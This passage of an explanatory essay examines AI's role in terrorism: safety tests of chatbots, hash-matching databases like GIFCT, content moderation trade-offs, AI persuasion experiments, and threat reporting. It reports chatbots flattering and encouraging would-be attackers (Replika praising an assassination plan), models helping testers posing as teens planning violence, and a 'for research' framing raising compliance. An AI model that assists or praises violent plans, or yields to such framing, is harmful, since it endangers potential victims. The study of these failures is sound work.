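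Tech Against Terrorism also asked 27 models almost 2,500 questions and judged that about a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused around 80 per cent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting guns. Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed answered 89 and 100 per cent of the questions. The organisation considers its results a minimum, because it asked questions only in English and never followed up.

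When the testers said that a request was for research, the models complied 42 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent, although the technical content hadn't changed. This bears directly on Jervis's second condition, because moderators and academics have honest reasons to ask about terrorist methods. If a model accepts every claim to be a researcher, it can't distinguish these users from attackers, but rejecting every claim would make it useless to them.

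It is harder to say how much the help matters. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that would-be attackers can already find bomb-making instructions online and that AI is unlikely to make attacks more successful. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will find most information eventually, but thinks having "a bomb-making coach" is a different matter. Both could be right about different people, because a coach adds little for a trained fighter but quite a lot for a teenager who would otherwise have given up.

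### Chatbots that agree with everything

A chatbot that wasn't built by extremists can also encourage an attacker. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, an AI girlfriend on the companion app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan wise. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years.

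An extremism expert in the workshops described the same fault in other companion bots. Developers make them supportive, so they may say "Follow your dreams" to a user who announces an attack, just as they would to a user with a harmless plan.

More recent chatbots have also failed safety tests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had testers pose as teenagers planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped them, and one encouraged violence in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Meta objected that simulated users don't behave like real ones, while Google and Character.AI said they had since tightened their safeguards, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*.

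The companies have a point about realism, but they can fix this fault, and an improvement in how a hosted chatbot responds to violent plans reaches every user at once. Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes plans for a benchmark that would let outsiders compare how chatbots handle such conversations.

### The shared fingerprint database

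Platforms can recognise known terrorist files by matching fingerprints, as they do with known abuse images. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that four technology companies founded in 2017, runs the shared list of fingerprints. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the list held about 2.4 million fingerprints at the end of 2025. They represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and only 200 texts.

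GIFCT's list started with material from groups under United Nations sanctions. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT added footage filmed by attackers, and later their manifestos. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so a match doesn't automatically lead to removal.

The Christchurch attack showed both the value and the limits of matching. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them during upload and the other 300,000 after they had reached the site. Users had cropped the video, re-edited it and filmed it off their screens, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. GIFCT's list now has over 90,000 fingerprints for the attack.

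AI makes such changes much easier. A cartoon remake of an execution film won't match the original's fingerprint, and ISD thinks cartoon versions of official propaganda could evade moderation. Borderline posts aren't matched either, because GIFCT reserves its list for severe material that its members broadly agree on.

The list gained about 123,500 fingerprints in 2025, but GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) had already put the number of distinct items at 408,000. Companies may mainly have added new versions of old files. Removals may also have offset additions, since companies can withdraw a fingerprint when they no longer keep the original. Either way, there is no sign that large amounts of new AI-made propaganda entered the list.

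Gaps in GIFCT's membership matter as much as gaps in the technology. X, a founding member, left in 2025. TikTok joined that year, but GIFCT doesn't list TikTok or Telegram among the services that use the database or connect to it.

### Propaganda, news and evidence

A fingerprint can be used to identify footage but not to determine why somebody posted it. The same ten-second clip of an execution may appear in a tribute, a news report and a human-rights group's evidence for a court. About three-quarters of the behaviour labels in GIFCT's database are for glorifying terrorism, a judgment that depends heavily on context.

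Wrongful removal can destroy evidence. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied largely on videos of killings from social media. Human Rights Watch found in 2020 that 619 of the social media posts it had cited as evidence in its reports, or 11 per cent, had disappeared. It couldn't always tell who had removed them or why. Witnesses who post such videos may have no other copy, and some have died by the time an investigator starts looking.

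Removal rules can also restrict the speech of a whole language community. The Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", has several meanings, and people use it in news reports and in mourning. Meta used to remove nearly every use of the word to refer to people the company considered dangerous. In 2024 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, found that the word had caused more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms.

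A language model could do better than fingerprint matching or a list of banned words, because it can read the caption, the comments and the account's earlier posts. How much better is uncertain, because good public tests on terrorist propaganda are scarce, and the closest evidence isn't encouraging. Kristina Gligorić and colleagues found in 2024 that language models often confused quoting hateful or false statements with making them, and so flagged people who quoted such statements to argue against them. Satire raises the same difficulty, since a cartoon that mocks Islamic State and one that celebrates it may use most of the same imagery.

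Suppose a platform finds 10,000 posts that match known terrorist footage, of which 2,000 are from journalists or witnesses and 8,000 are propaganda. Removing every match would take down all 2,000 legitimate posts. A model that correctly identifies 90 per cent of the legitimate posts, but misclassifies 5 per cent of the propaganda as legitimate, would keep 1,800 legitimate posts up and also leave up 400 pieces of propaganda. Some platforms would reasonably reject that trade-off in the first hours after an attack and accept it a month later.

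Platforms can avoid part of the dilemma by hiding a video from the public while keeping a copy for investigators. This preserves evidence for a trial, but it doesn't help a journalist whose report has disappeared. Outsiders would also need a way to check the shared list. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations for making the list more transparent and accurate. By the end of 2025, members had left feedback on only about 2 per cent of the fingerprints, though they mostly agreed with the labels.

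### Arguing with people instead

Removing extremist content doesn't change anyone's mind, so some defenders would rather use AI to persuade people. The experts Kelley and colleagues consulted wanted to use it to test counter-messages and to make their own memes and videos. In one of their optimistic stories, an avatar of Taylor Swift talks an activist out of an attack.

In the best-known experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans in 2024 to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with some of them for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given, while the others chatted about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, or roughly 17 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the group that had the unrelated chat. The difference was still there two months later.

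Follow-up experiments, many by the same researchers, have also found that these conversations work. In a 2025 experiment with 955 people, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well for them as for the other participants, so the arguments seem to matter more than who makes them.

But extremists can use the same method. Costello and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 2,724 Americans in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This instruction gives honest defenders some advantage on hosted models, but nobody can impose it on an extremist who runs an open-weight model.

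Results outside the laboratory are less promising. In a 2024 study, Dominik Bär and colleagues tested replies to hateful posts by 2,664 users of Twitter (now X). A standard warning about the consequences of hate speech reduced later hate. Replies that a language model tailored to each post didn't, and may have made things worse. Unlike the people in Costello's experiment, these users hadn't agreed to a conversation, and a stranger's reply simply appeared under their post.

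Most people who believe in a conspiracy theory never hurt anyone, and some attackers hardly care about ideology. A 2020 review of experiments by Sarah Carthy and colleagues, which predates modern chatbots, found that counter-messages reduced some risk factors, such as hostility to other groups, but did not clearly reduce the intention to act violently. Actual violence is too rare to measure in such experiments. Even if one in 10,000 participants would attack someone without the intervention, a trial of 2,190 people would have only about a 20% chance of including such a person.

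### Known groups, known files and plans

Jervis's second condition holds best when the attacker belongs to a known group. A platform can ban everything that Islamic State's official outlets publish without judging each video, and American law criminalizes material support for groups on the government's terrorist list. Extremists respond by hiding their connection to the group. GNET's *Create, Share, and Support* (2026) describes Islamic State supporters who use CapCut, an ordinary video editor, to make "no-brand" propaganda. Violence Prevention Network reports that when the German government banned the Islamist group Muslim Interaktiv in November 2025, many of the groups active online renamed their channels and kept their followers.

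Costs follow the same pattern. Checking an upload against GIFCT's list takes almost no effort, while deciding whether a meme in Indonesian is a joke or a recruiting message may require a reviewer who knows the country's politics. GNET notes that free or cheap apps let anyone produce such videos quickly and in large numbers. For borderline propaganda, Jervis's cost ratio therefore also favors the attacker, and stricter automatic removal mostly shifts the burden to innocent users.

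Attack planning is easier to recognise because few people other than attackers need to study a particular school's entrances, work out how to get a gun and ask how quickly the police will arrive. Jervis thought tanks revealed an aggressor for the same reason. The combination of these questions is rarely innocent, even if each may be on its own, and the company that runs a chatbot can see all of them together.

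An AI company that notices a possible threat still has to decide what to do. In February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after allegedly planning the attack with ChatGPT. According to Windeler and Rice, OpenAI didn't contact local police, although its safety team had recommended it. DW reports that the province will sue OpenAI. Whatever this attacker's motive, a company would face the same choice about whether to contact police if a user were planning a terrorist attack.

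If a company reported every user who seemed to have a one in 100 chance of carrying out an attack, the police would look into 99 harmless people for each attacker. Many people would accept that if it meant a phone call or a quiet visit, but far fewer would accept armed raids. Frequent reports might also lead troubled people to stop confiding in a chatbot that could have talked them down, and to turn instead to an extremist channel where nobody will report them.
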